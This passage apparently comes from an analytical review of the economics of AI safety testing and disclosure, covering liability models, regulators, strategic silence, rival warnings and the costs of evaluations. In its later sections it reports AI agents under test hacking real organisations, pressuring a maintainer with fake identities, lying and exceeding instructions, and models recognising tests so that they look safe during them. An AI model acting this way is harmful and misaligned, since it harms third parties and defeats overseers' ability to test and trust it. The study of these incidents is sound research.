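They found that the disclosure rule makes no difference if firms must compensate customers for all harm. Customers then have no reason to care about the risk, and firms test for their own purposes. This result holds only if liability is large enough and the firm can pay. Friehe and Schulte, in *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, found that a firm that is only partly liable may learn too little about its product, and that even a fully liable firm may spend too much on learning.

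Developers can also choose tests with publication in mind. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied sellers who do not yet know the quality of their product and decide which test to run and disclose. They concluded that pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate this market, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass.

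### Regulators that can punish only what they can prove

A firm has a stronger reason to stay ignorant if a regulator needs proof of harm to fine it. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus modelled a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. Putting more resources into investigation makes the firm more likely to discover the harm, which then becomes public, and less likely to finish the product.

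The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. If the harm is known, it can either ban the product, or allow it and fine the firm up to its whole profit. If the harm is unknown, it can investigate within a fixed budget, and the law may let it ban the product without proof. It considers consumers and fines but not the firm's profit, so it tends to be more cautious than a planner who counts everyone's gains.

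Figueroa and colleagues first asked which rules would lead this regulator to make efficient decisions. The answer depends on how the expected harm compares with the product's benefits.

| Expected harm | Bans without proof | Fines | What the firm gains by investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below consumers' benefit | Irrelevant, since the regulator allows the product | Any level | Nothing, since evidence can only bring a fine or a ban |
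| Between consumers' benefit and the total benefit including profit | Forbidden | Large enough to offset consumers' net loss | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Above the total benefit | Allowed | The firm's whole profit | Nothing, since evidence may avert a ban but the fine takes all the profit |

In all three cases the firm does no investigation. To change that, the rules have to make ignorance expensive. The firm will investigate only if

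K − U > s × U

where K is its expected profit once the harm is known, U is its expected profit if it enters the market with the harm unknown, and s measures how quickly its chance of finishing the product falls as it moves the first resources out of development.

Suppose a finished product earns 1 if nobody discovers its harm and the regulator allows it. Once the harm is known, fines and bans reduce this to 0.6 on average. The regulator's own investigation succeeds 30% of the time. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, the firm expects 0.88 when it has no evidence of harm and 0.60 when it does, so it would refuse to investigate even if investigating used no resources. If the regulator bans such products, the firm expects only 0.18 without evidence. In that case, if the chance of finishing the product equals the share of resources spent on development, the firm does best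 by putting 29% of its resources into investigation.

A better-funded regulator can remove the firm's incentive to investigate. If the regulator's investigations succeed 60% of the time, the firm expects a payoff of 0.36 without evidence, so it relies on the regulator instead of investigating. Figueroa and colleagues found that getting the firm to investigate efficiently requires limiting the regulator's budget and fines while allowing it to ban products without proof. This is impossible if the expected harm is less than the benefit to consumers, because the regulator would not want to ban the product.

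Inducing the firm to investigate is often not worth these distortions. In a numerical example with a consumer benefit of 1 and a total benefit of 2, the firm should ideally spend 34% to 40% of its resources on investigation when the expected harm is between 1.22 and 1.49, but under the best available rules it spends nothing. Those rules induce investigation only once the expected harm reaches 1.65. The share of resources the firm spends on it then rises from 38% to 46% as the expected harm increases to 2.46.

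Competition makes each firm investigate less, because it could use those resources to help win the market. In another example, a lone firm spends 47.5% of its resources on investigation. Two rivals spend nothing if the better-funded product nearly always wins, and about 29% each if luck plays a large part. In that second case, the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm is 50%, slightly higher than with a single firm.

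Two assumptions limit how far these results apply to AI. The model covers products that a firm can't easily modify, whereas a developer that finds a fault can often retrain its system. The model also assumes that the firm can't hide what it finds. Figueroa and colleagues expect that allowing concealment would make the regulator more cautious, which could raise or lower the firm's incentive to investigate.

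### Choosing when to publish

Developers have some control over when their findings become public. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a firm that knows the current state of its technology and reputation, while outsiders see only occasional, noisy signals about performance and safety. The signals arrive at random times, but the firm sets their average frequency and can reduce it to zero.

The firm also has two real options. A patch, such as a small retraining or a price change, is cheap and easy to reverse. A pivot, such as a new base model, costs more and is harder to undo. The firm patches when its private state falls to a lower threshold, pivots when it rises to an upper one, and waits while the state is between the two. Each option has its own target level, to which it moves the state.

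Buhai found that if controlling publication is cheap enough, the firm should announce short periods of silence around the points where it is about to act. During these periods, the public's estimate of the firm's state changes predictably, without sudden jumps. Customers do not treat the silence as bad news, because the firm announced its publication rule in advance and everyone can see when publication is off.

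Outsiders are usually suspicious of silence, and this exception is narrow. In one version of the model, the firm goes silent whenever its private state is within an announced range, so outsiders can infer from its silence that the state is in that range. Buhai shows that the effect of this inference becomes negligible as the range shrinks. Outsiders would presumably still be suspicious of a developer that stopped publishing safety results for months without explanation.

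The model predicts that a firm's evaluation reports and safety notices will become less frequent and vary less just before a major release, with a burst of news at the release itself. It also predicts that published performance and safety measures will settle at one level after patches and another after pivots, rather than improve smoothly. Debt should not affect the timing of patches that are easy to reverse, but it may distort the timing of pivots.

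Buhai proposed these as tests of the model but did not run them. A quiet period before a release would be weak evidence for the model, since staff may be too busy with the new system to write about the old one. The prediction about debt is more distinctive because staff being busy would not imply it.

The firm in this model always knows its own state, so when it stays silent, only outsiders are uninformed. Being able to delay publication probably makes a developer more willing to test, because it can prepare a patch before making a bad result public.

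### Warnings that rivals reinterpret or doubt

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a laboratory with verifiable evidence that its system has a dangerous capability. Publishing a warning lets defenders prepare, which lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt the laboratory too. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so the warning is also evidence that the laboratory is ahead, and a rival may respond by speeding up its own research. An advanced laboratory has the most to lose from this, so it is more likely to stay silent.

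In Ding's numerical example, a laboratory gains 4 by reporting, mostly from a subsidy. Among laboratories with evidence of danger, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others publish it, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. If a larger subsidy raises the gain to 7, these shares rise to 33% and 50%. The rival then speeds up after every warning, and warnings increase the risk of an accident instead of reducing it. Without a subsidy, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk, because a laboratory accepts the competitive loss only if it expects the warning to make an accident less likely.

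A laboratory loses nothing by having the evidence as long as it can stay silent. Ding does not model the decision to test, but the figures suggest that a duty to publish could discourage testing. The rival would speed up after every compulsory warning, a loss of 3 for an advanced laboratory, while the defenders' work would be worth only 0.75 to it without a subsidy. The laboratory would therefore do better not to run the evaluation unless it had some other use for the result. Ding notes that mandatory rules may change which evaluations firms run.

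Confidential reporting reduces the problem. In the example with a gain of 4, Ding added a private channel that the rival can't see but that reaches somewhat fewer defenders. The share of public warnings that make the rival speed up fell from 61% to 8%, and the share of advanced laboratories that report, publicly or privately, rose from 18% to 31%.

In Ding's model, the rival never doubts that the danger is real, but actual rivals may. According to Ding, OpenAI's chief executive called the way Anthropic presented the dangers of Claude Mythos "fear-based marketing".

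*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, examines this kind of distrust between two laboratories. Each has a private system for detecting signs of danger, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The laboratories can fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, in which they are so afraid of losing their position in the race that they set the level of risk at which they would act too high for even compelling warnings to lead to joint action.

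The paper also finds that a laboratory can undermine trust by disclosing selectively to make a danger look worse. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance of serious danger, and that the laboratory always warns when the danger is real. By Bayes' rule, a warning raises the rival's estimate to only 33% if the laboratory would also warn half of the time when there is no danger, and to 83% if it would do so only 5% of the time. According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

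This condition is awkward for a laboratory with a large lead, because its rivals may be unable to reproduce the dangerous behaviour for months. It may also weaken the case for investing in a good warning system, since part of a warning's value is in getting others to slow down too.

### Whether AI models look before they launch

Companies' decisions to avoid safety evidence are hard to study through experiments. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) reports an experiment on AI models instead. Earlier experiments had shown that people sometimes avoid facts that would make a selfish choice harder to justify, and Tafveez designed a benchmark called SAFE to test whether models do the same.

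In each of 900 scenarios, a model decides whether to inspect safety evidence or immediately deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity. If it inspects, it sees the finding and then chooses whether to halt, proceed or partly fix the problem. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing. The scenarios vary in the probability and severity of a problem, how the evidence is presented, and how many points are deducted for getting it, from 0 to 60. In a separate condition, asking for the evidence may trigger a review that cancels the project.

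When a scenario offered a named safety report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. The rate for o3 rose with severity, from 15% for negligible problems to 89% for the most serious ones.

The probability of a problem mattered much less. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points. For a player that cared only about points and expected every problem to cause a failure, inspection would be worth 15 points at 10% and 105 points at 70%. Such a player would not spend 30 or 60 points on inspection at 10%, but would spend any of the listed amounts at 70%.

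Tafveez varied the cost and the consequences of inspection separately in 50 selected scenarios to find out why models skipped the evidence. The figures are the percentage of runs in which each model inspected the evidence.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty to act on the finding | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Free, duty to fix problems, possible delay or cancellation | 100 | 40 | 100 | 90 |
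| Costs 60 points, no duty | 33 | 18 | 72 | 32 |

The cost of inspection made every model inspect less often, while the duty had that effect on only two, mostly because it put the project at risk of cancellation. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the possibility of cancellation, o3's inspection rate recovered from 40% to 86% and Sonnet's from 90% to 96%. With the 60-point cost in place, adding a duty made GPT-5.5 and Opus inspect more often, perhaps because it made inspection look like a required procedure.

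No model's explanation for skipping the evidence was labeled strategic ignorance. This is weak evidence against strategic ignorance, because the classification rules gave priority to explanations that compared costs and benefits, and every scenario supplied the numbers for such a comparison. The models' explanations were also unreliable. When Tafveez raised the probability of a problem in scenarios where Sonnet had skipped the evidence, Sonnet mentioned the change more than 90% of the time but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

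These results are only an analogy for firms. The models answered a single prompt that told them the evidence existed and what it would cost, whereas a company must decide which dangers to look for. The models were playing for points, and the scenarios had no managers whose careers depended on the launch. Most importantly, no court could search their files, and no customer or rival could draw conclusions from their silence. A company that knows about problems and ignores a duty to fix them could be sued, whereas a model that ignores that duty in this game loses nothing by knowing.

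## What real evaluations reveal and what they cost

The detection rates in the earlier examples are assumptions, and no published measurement can replace them. To measure a safety test's detection rate (β), researchers would have to run it on many AI systems already known to be safe or unsafe, much as doctors check a blood test on patients with a confirmed diagnosis, and nobody has such a collection. There is better evidence about what the tests cover, how long they take and who runs them.

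### What the tests cover

Researchers can measure detection for narrow tasks. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to find cases of a model cheating on a test. AISI checked the monitor against examples of cheating that its staff had found by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. This check shows how well the monitor detects a known fault, but not how often a whole evaluation exposes an unsafe system.

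An evaluation's overall detection rate also depends on its scope. AISI's tests cover areas including cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors should also examine dangers that tests of a model alone can miss, such as theft of the model, users' addiction to AI and poor safety decisions inside the company. If a set of tests covers the relevant danger in 70% of unsafe systems and exposes 80% of those, its overall detection rate is 0.56, barely above the critical rate of 0.5 that a free test needs to be useful to a developer that can withdraw its system.

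Short tests can also miss behaviour that takes time to appear. Anthropic ran a 24-hour review of its Claude Mythos Preview model before using it more widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only in later, monitored internal use. This supports Gans's argument that developers can learn more from a model's use than from laboratory tests, although Anthropic learned from its own staff's use and did not need customers.

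Even a detailed test may not lead to a clear decision. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a biology exercise from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and risks. In each of two scenarios, 16 participants worked with the model on a 16-hour task. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but asked what score would have crossed it and doubted that the method would predict a sudden jump in ability. Without a stated threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether any plausible result would have changed the developer's decision.

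### Rare faults and small samples

AI models do not behave the same way every time, so a test's chance of detecting a problem depends on how many times testers run it. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

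If a fault appears in a share r of runs, the chance that n independent runs expose it at least once is

1 − (1 − r)^n

Mythos 5 showed the fault in about 21% of runs, a rate at which ten runs would expose it 90% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol showed it in about 3%, so ten runs would expose it only 25% of the time, and testers would need about 80 runs to reach 90%. The other five models took no such action in 44 total runs, about nine each. A model with GPT-5.6 Sol's fault rate would have a 77% chance of showing no fault in nine runs.

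The formula assumes that runs do not affect one another. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Runs that influence each other usually provide less information than the same number of independent runs.

### When a model recognises the test

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI has said its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

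A model can notice that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to measure the awareness that does affect behaviour. An investigator examined the model's internal workings, and a judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card barely estimates how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour.

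The direction matters a great deal for a launch decision. The earlier system had a 20% prior risk of being unsafe, and it faced a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems and an outside evaluation that catches 70%. Suppose that 30% of unsafe systems recognise every test and behave well during it, while the tests catch the rest at their usual rates.

| Clean results from | Remaining risk if no unsafe system hides | Remaining risk if 30% of them hide |
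|---|---|---|
| The developer's test | 4.8% | 9.9% |
| Both tests | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| Any number of similar tests | close to 0% | at least 7.0% |

The developer still breaks even at 10%, so a clean result from its own test now barely justifies a launch. An outside evaluation helps much less than before, because systems that evade one test also evade the other, even if the testers use different questions.

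The 30% is an illustrative figure for the share of unsafe systems that would pass a test because they recognised it. Nobody has published an estimate of that share. Anthropic's 43% is not one, because it is a share of transcripts from one model, and a choice shaped by awareness of the test may have nothing to do with hiding a danger.

Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated repeat of AISI's July test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning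 describes the situation as simulated.

That seems sensible, though some of these warnings may be false alarms, which the simple model rules out. If the test in the example wrongly flagged 10% of safe systems, the value of testing, before the fee, would fall from 0.44 to 0.36, because the developer would shelve some safe products. A clean result would be only slightly less reassuring, leaving a risk of 5.3% instead of 4.8%.

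Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the same kind of test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or better recognition of the test. If the cause was training, the risk has gone down, but if it was recognition, the test has become weaker and the risk may be unchanged.

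Choi and colleagues assume that a launch reveals every unsafe system within one period, but a developer can learn from a launch only if it can see what its system is doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. A developer may therefore overestimate what it would learn from an early release as well as from a test.

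### Staff time, money and delay

Developers and evaluators rarely publish what a safety test costs, so there is no good figure for the test fee (c). Staff time gives a rough idea. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 person-weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

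If such a project cost $500,000 at commercial rates and a safe system earned $100 million per period, the fee would be 0.005 of one period's earnings, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 in the earlier examples. These dollar figures are invented, and they leave out computing and the developer's own staff time, which could cost more than the fee. But for a successful product, the salaries of a small team of testers are unlikely to determine whether a test is worth its cost.

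Delay could matter much more. If a model sells for a year before a better one replaces it, an eleven-week delay costs about 21% of its sales, and a 24-hour review costs 0.3%. A developer loses these sales only if it holds back the launch until the test is finished. Many tests can run while the developer is still preparing the product, so the length of an evaluation is only an upper limit on the delay.

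Some work is quick because it answers a narrow question. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how its agents had behaved during a hacking incident. METR's account, which beSpacific republished as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), focuses on a single week. Experiments with human participants take much longer.

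### A biology trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), one of the most careful public tests of a dangerous capability, tested whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work needed to make a virus. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

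The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus.

Only 4 of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that fell just short of significance. Participants with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

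The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent virus makers within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the true completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, I roughly calculate that a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference on its main measure only about three times in ten. That is similar to the detection rate of the weaker test in the single-developer example.

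To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction to a doubling.

The trial also took a lot of time. With full attendance, participants would have worked about 24,000 hours, and the trial also needed laboratory staff and supplies. Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. A week earlier, Anthropic had issued a report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, a model that did not exist during the trial. Mythos 5.2 followed in November.

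The models in this trial were already available, so no developer could have waited for its results before deciding whether to launch them. For developers of later models, the trial is outside evidence about a predecessor, and it probably understates what the later models can do. Participants using AI struggled with DNA assembly partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials, a weakness that newer models may not share. A developer that relied on the result in 2026 would have had to assume that a year of progress made little difference.

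### Who produces outside evidence

Most independent assessments still rely on public information and products that anyone can use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. When developers give outsiders deeper access, they usually do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The detection rate of outside evidence (q) therefore depends partly on the developer, although it was fixed in the earlier examples.

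In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work. METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive information.

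METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much these limits can matter. It states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose the existence of the redactions, but readers have to trust its judgment on much of the rest. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

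OpenAI announced similar agreements in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators may give the company they work in evidence at almost no cost, since METR charged nothing. Rivals get much less from the evaluation, because the details that would help them judge their own systems may also help them build better ones, which gives the developer reason to redact them. Close access can therefore raise q for the company under study while leaving it low for everyone else, which makes it harder to free-ride on a rival's evaluation.

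The evidence also tends to arrive late. Anthropic reported on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February, and METR (2026) published a review on 12 March. Another Anthropic report from February, on the risks of automated research, was not followed by a METR (2026) review until 8 May. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That disagreement became public sixteen weeks after the date it concerned.

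Such delays matter more when models improve faster. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, though the figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. At double the rate, a six-month-old result is about as outdated as a year-old result used to be.

### How far a result carries over

Nobody has estimated the risk correlation (ρ) between AI systems. That would require results for many pairs of systems from tests equally good at exposing faults in each, and only a few comparisons are available. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and five of the seven models took none. In the later simulations, however, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several developers, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5. Models may therefore share the same type of fault but show it at very different rates.

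A result may not even carry over between two versions of the same model. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share one underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. A test with the safeguards off shows what could happen if they failed, but it can overstate the danger of the version most customers use. The surrounding software and the way people use a system can also change, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

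Imperfect tests and imperfect correlation compound each other. In the example with a 20% prior risk and an 80% detection rate, a system's own clean result cuts its risk to 4.8%. If the developer relies on its predecessor's clean result instead, and the correlation between the two is 0.5, the remaining risk is

(0.20 − 0.8 × 0.12) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.20) = 12.4%

Here 0.12 is the probability that both systems are unsafe. The developer would need a correlation above about 0.66 to bring the risk below its break-even level of 10%. It is unknown whether real successors meet that standard, and a developer that has just made its system much more capable has reason to doubt that its own does.

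### Harm during testing

All the models so far assume that a system does no harm until its developer launches it. Two incidents in July 2026 contradict this.

In one cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The attack lasted several days, and agents later compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in.

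The other incident occurred during AISI's cybersecurity test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure one of its maintainers, who refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. It stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and temporarily disabled internal access to its most capable models. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI then scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour.

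Such harm can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models under evaluation gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The fourth happened in January but was found only in August, because the initial search had missed a set of transcripts. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

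The single-developer model can include this hazard. Let a be the probability that an unsafe system causes harm during the test, and H what that harm costs the developer. Then

value of testing first = δ × [(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L] − c − λaH

For the system with a 20% risk, testing is worth 0.44 before the fee. If an unsafe system has a one in ten chance of causing an accident during the test, and that accident costs as much as one after launch (H = 9), the value falls to 0.26. With a fee of 0.3, testing would then lose money, and the developer would do better to shelve the system. This assumes that the developer also stops using the system internally, since internal use can cause harm even if the system is never sold.

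The hazard depends heavily on how testers set up the test. AISI had enabled internet access and disabled the models' cyber safeguards to find out the most the models could do. Customers would not normally get the models in that form. AISI has since tightened its network controls and is adding live monitoring, while trying to keep its tests realistic. Stricter isolation makes an accident less likely, but it can also make a test easier for a model to detect, and it would have prevented AISI from seeing how these agents behave towards real people.

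## What developers have done before release

If developers weigh tests as the models assume, those that follow a rival onto the market should skip their own tests more often than the leader does, because they have already learned much of what a test would show from the leader's safe launch. Developers with little to lose from an accident should also skip more tests. For example, a developer that can withdraw its system and has a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems does best to launch untested at risks up to 12% if its liability is 9, and up to 56% if its liability is 1. A developer should also test less if it expects good outside evidence before it has to decide.

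Public information allows only a rough check of these predictions. Developers may announce a cancelled launch but have little reason to disclose that they skipped a test, so the known cases probably make the industry look more careful than it is.

### Launches that OpenAI and Anthropic held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). These problems came up in internal tests, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

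Adner and Levinthal suggested looking for this kind of evidence, a launch that a company cancelled because of a bad result. But OpenAI gave up less by cancelling than a developer with nothing else to sell would have. Gangwar notes that it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before.

Suppose a developer's old model earns 0.8 per period and a safe new one would earn 1. Launching the new model adds only 0.2, while an accident costs the liability of 9 plus the 0.8 that the old model would have earned. The break-even risk for one period is therefore 2%, compared with 10% for a developer without an older product. With a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems, the developer with the old model tests at risks between 2.5% and 9.3% and shelves anything riskier, while the developer without one tests between 12.2% and 35.7%. A company with a strong product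 already on sale has reason to be more cautious than a newcomer, even if both care only about profit.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite a worrying result. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classified the model as the company's first to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for the release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes similar decisions in 2025, when several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Adding safeguards may be a more common response to a bad result than cancelling the launch.

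Anthropic began using a first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and gave selected partners access in April through Project Glasswing. According to the essay *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic still had not released Mythos to the public four months after internal use began.

### The Mythos release as a game

In July 2026, Landolt and colleagues modelled this kind of release as a game with three players. The laboratory moves first and can choose a window during which software defenders have the new model while attackers have only its predecessor. It can also release the model to everyone at once or withhold it from everyone.

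Defenders and attackers then race to find the same flaws. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users install the patch gradually. An attacker has only to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a patch that has already shipped. Each attempt takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model. The laboratory's payoff is

payoff = defenders' welfare − (weekly cost of delay × weeks of delay)

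Landolt and colleagues could not observe the probabilities, so they had five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimate them from benchmark results and developers' reports. They took the speed of patching from industry data, which imply that a patch reaches all users after about nine weeks. There is no public data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and settled on 0.05 a week, on a scale where a week of attacks on unpatched software does damage of 1.

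The last two rows of the table follow from the panel's estimates for a single flaw, leaving aside attackers who copy a patch.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly chance of finding the flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Weekly chance of writing an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Weekly chance of writing a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Weekly chance of testing the patch successfully | 29% | 37% |
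| Average time until an exploit is ready | 11.7 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Average time until a patch ships | 13.2 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Defenders benefit from having a better model than the attackers. If both sides have Mythos, the exploit is ready about three weeks before the patch, but if only the defenders have it, the patch ships about a week and a half before the exploit. When both sides moved together from GPT-4o to Mythos in the full game, attacks became more frequent and defenders' welfare hardly changed.

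For Mythos, the laboratory's best choice was to give defenders a head start of 24 weeks if two flaws were at stake and 12 weeks if there was only one. The 24-week head start raised defenders' welfare by 3.48 compared with a public release and reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth. Landolt and colleagues redrew the estimated probabilities 150 times for each of four successive model releases. A head start for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, and the share was highest for Mythos.

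This result depends on the laboratory treating defenders' losses as its own. A 24-week delay lowers its payoff by 1.2, but counting the defenders' full gain leaves it 2.28 ahead. If it counted only a third of that gain, the same delay would leave it slightly worse off than an immediate public release, though a shorter delay might still leave it better off. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the window a laboratory chooses can fall short of what is best for society. The game therefore gives the public a good reason to want restricted releases, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic profited from one.

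The 24 weeks should not be taken literally either, since the estimates come from a language model and the cost of delay is an assumption. The game also has no safety test. Every player knows what the new model can do, so delay provides protection rather than information, and waiting has no option value in the usual sense.

OpenAI has since made a similar case in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls the present a "defender's window" and proposes equipping defenders to fix weaknesses before the ability to attack them spreads.

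### Developers that publish little

Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish protocols for evaluating their models for severe risks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that only twelve companies had published one by December 2025. It checked each policy for nine elements, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights and a schedule for evaluations.

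| Developer | Elements present, out of nine | Schedule for evaluations | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 8 | Yes | No |
| Magic | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | 6 | No | No |
| Naver | 5 | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | 5 | No | Yes |
| Cohere | 4 | No | No |

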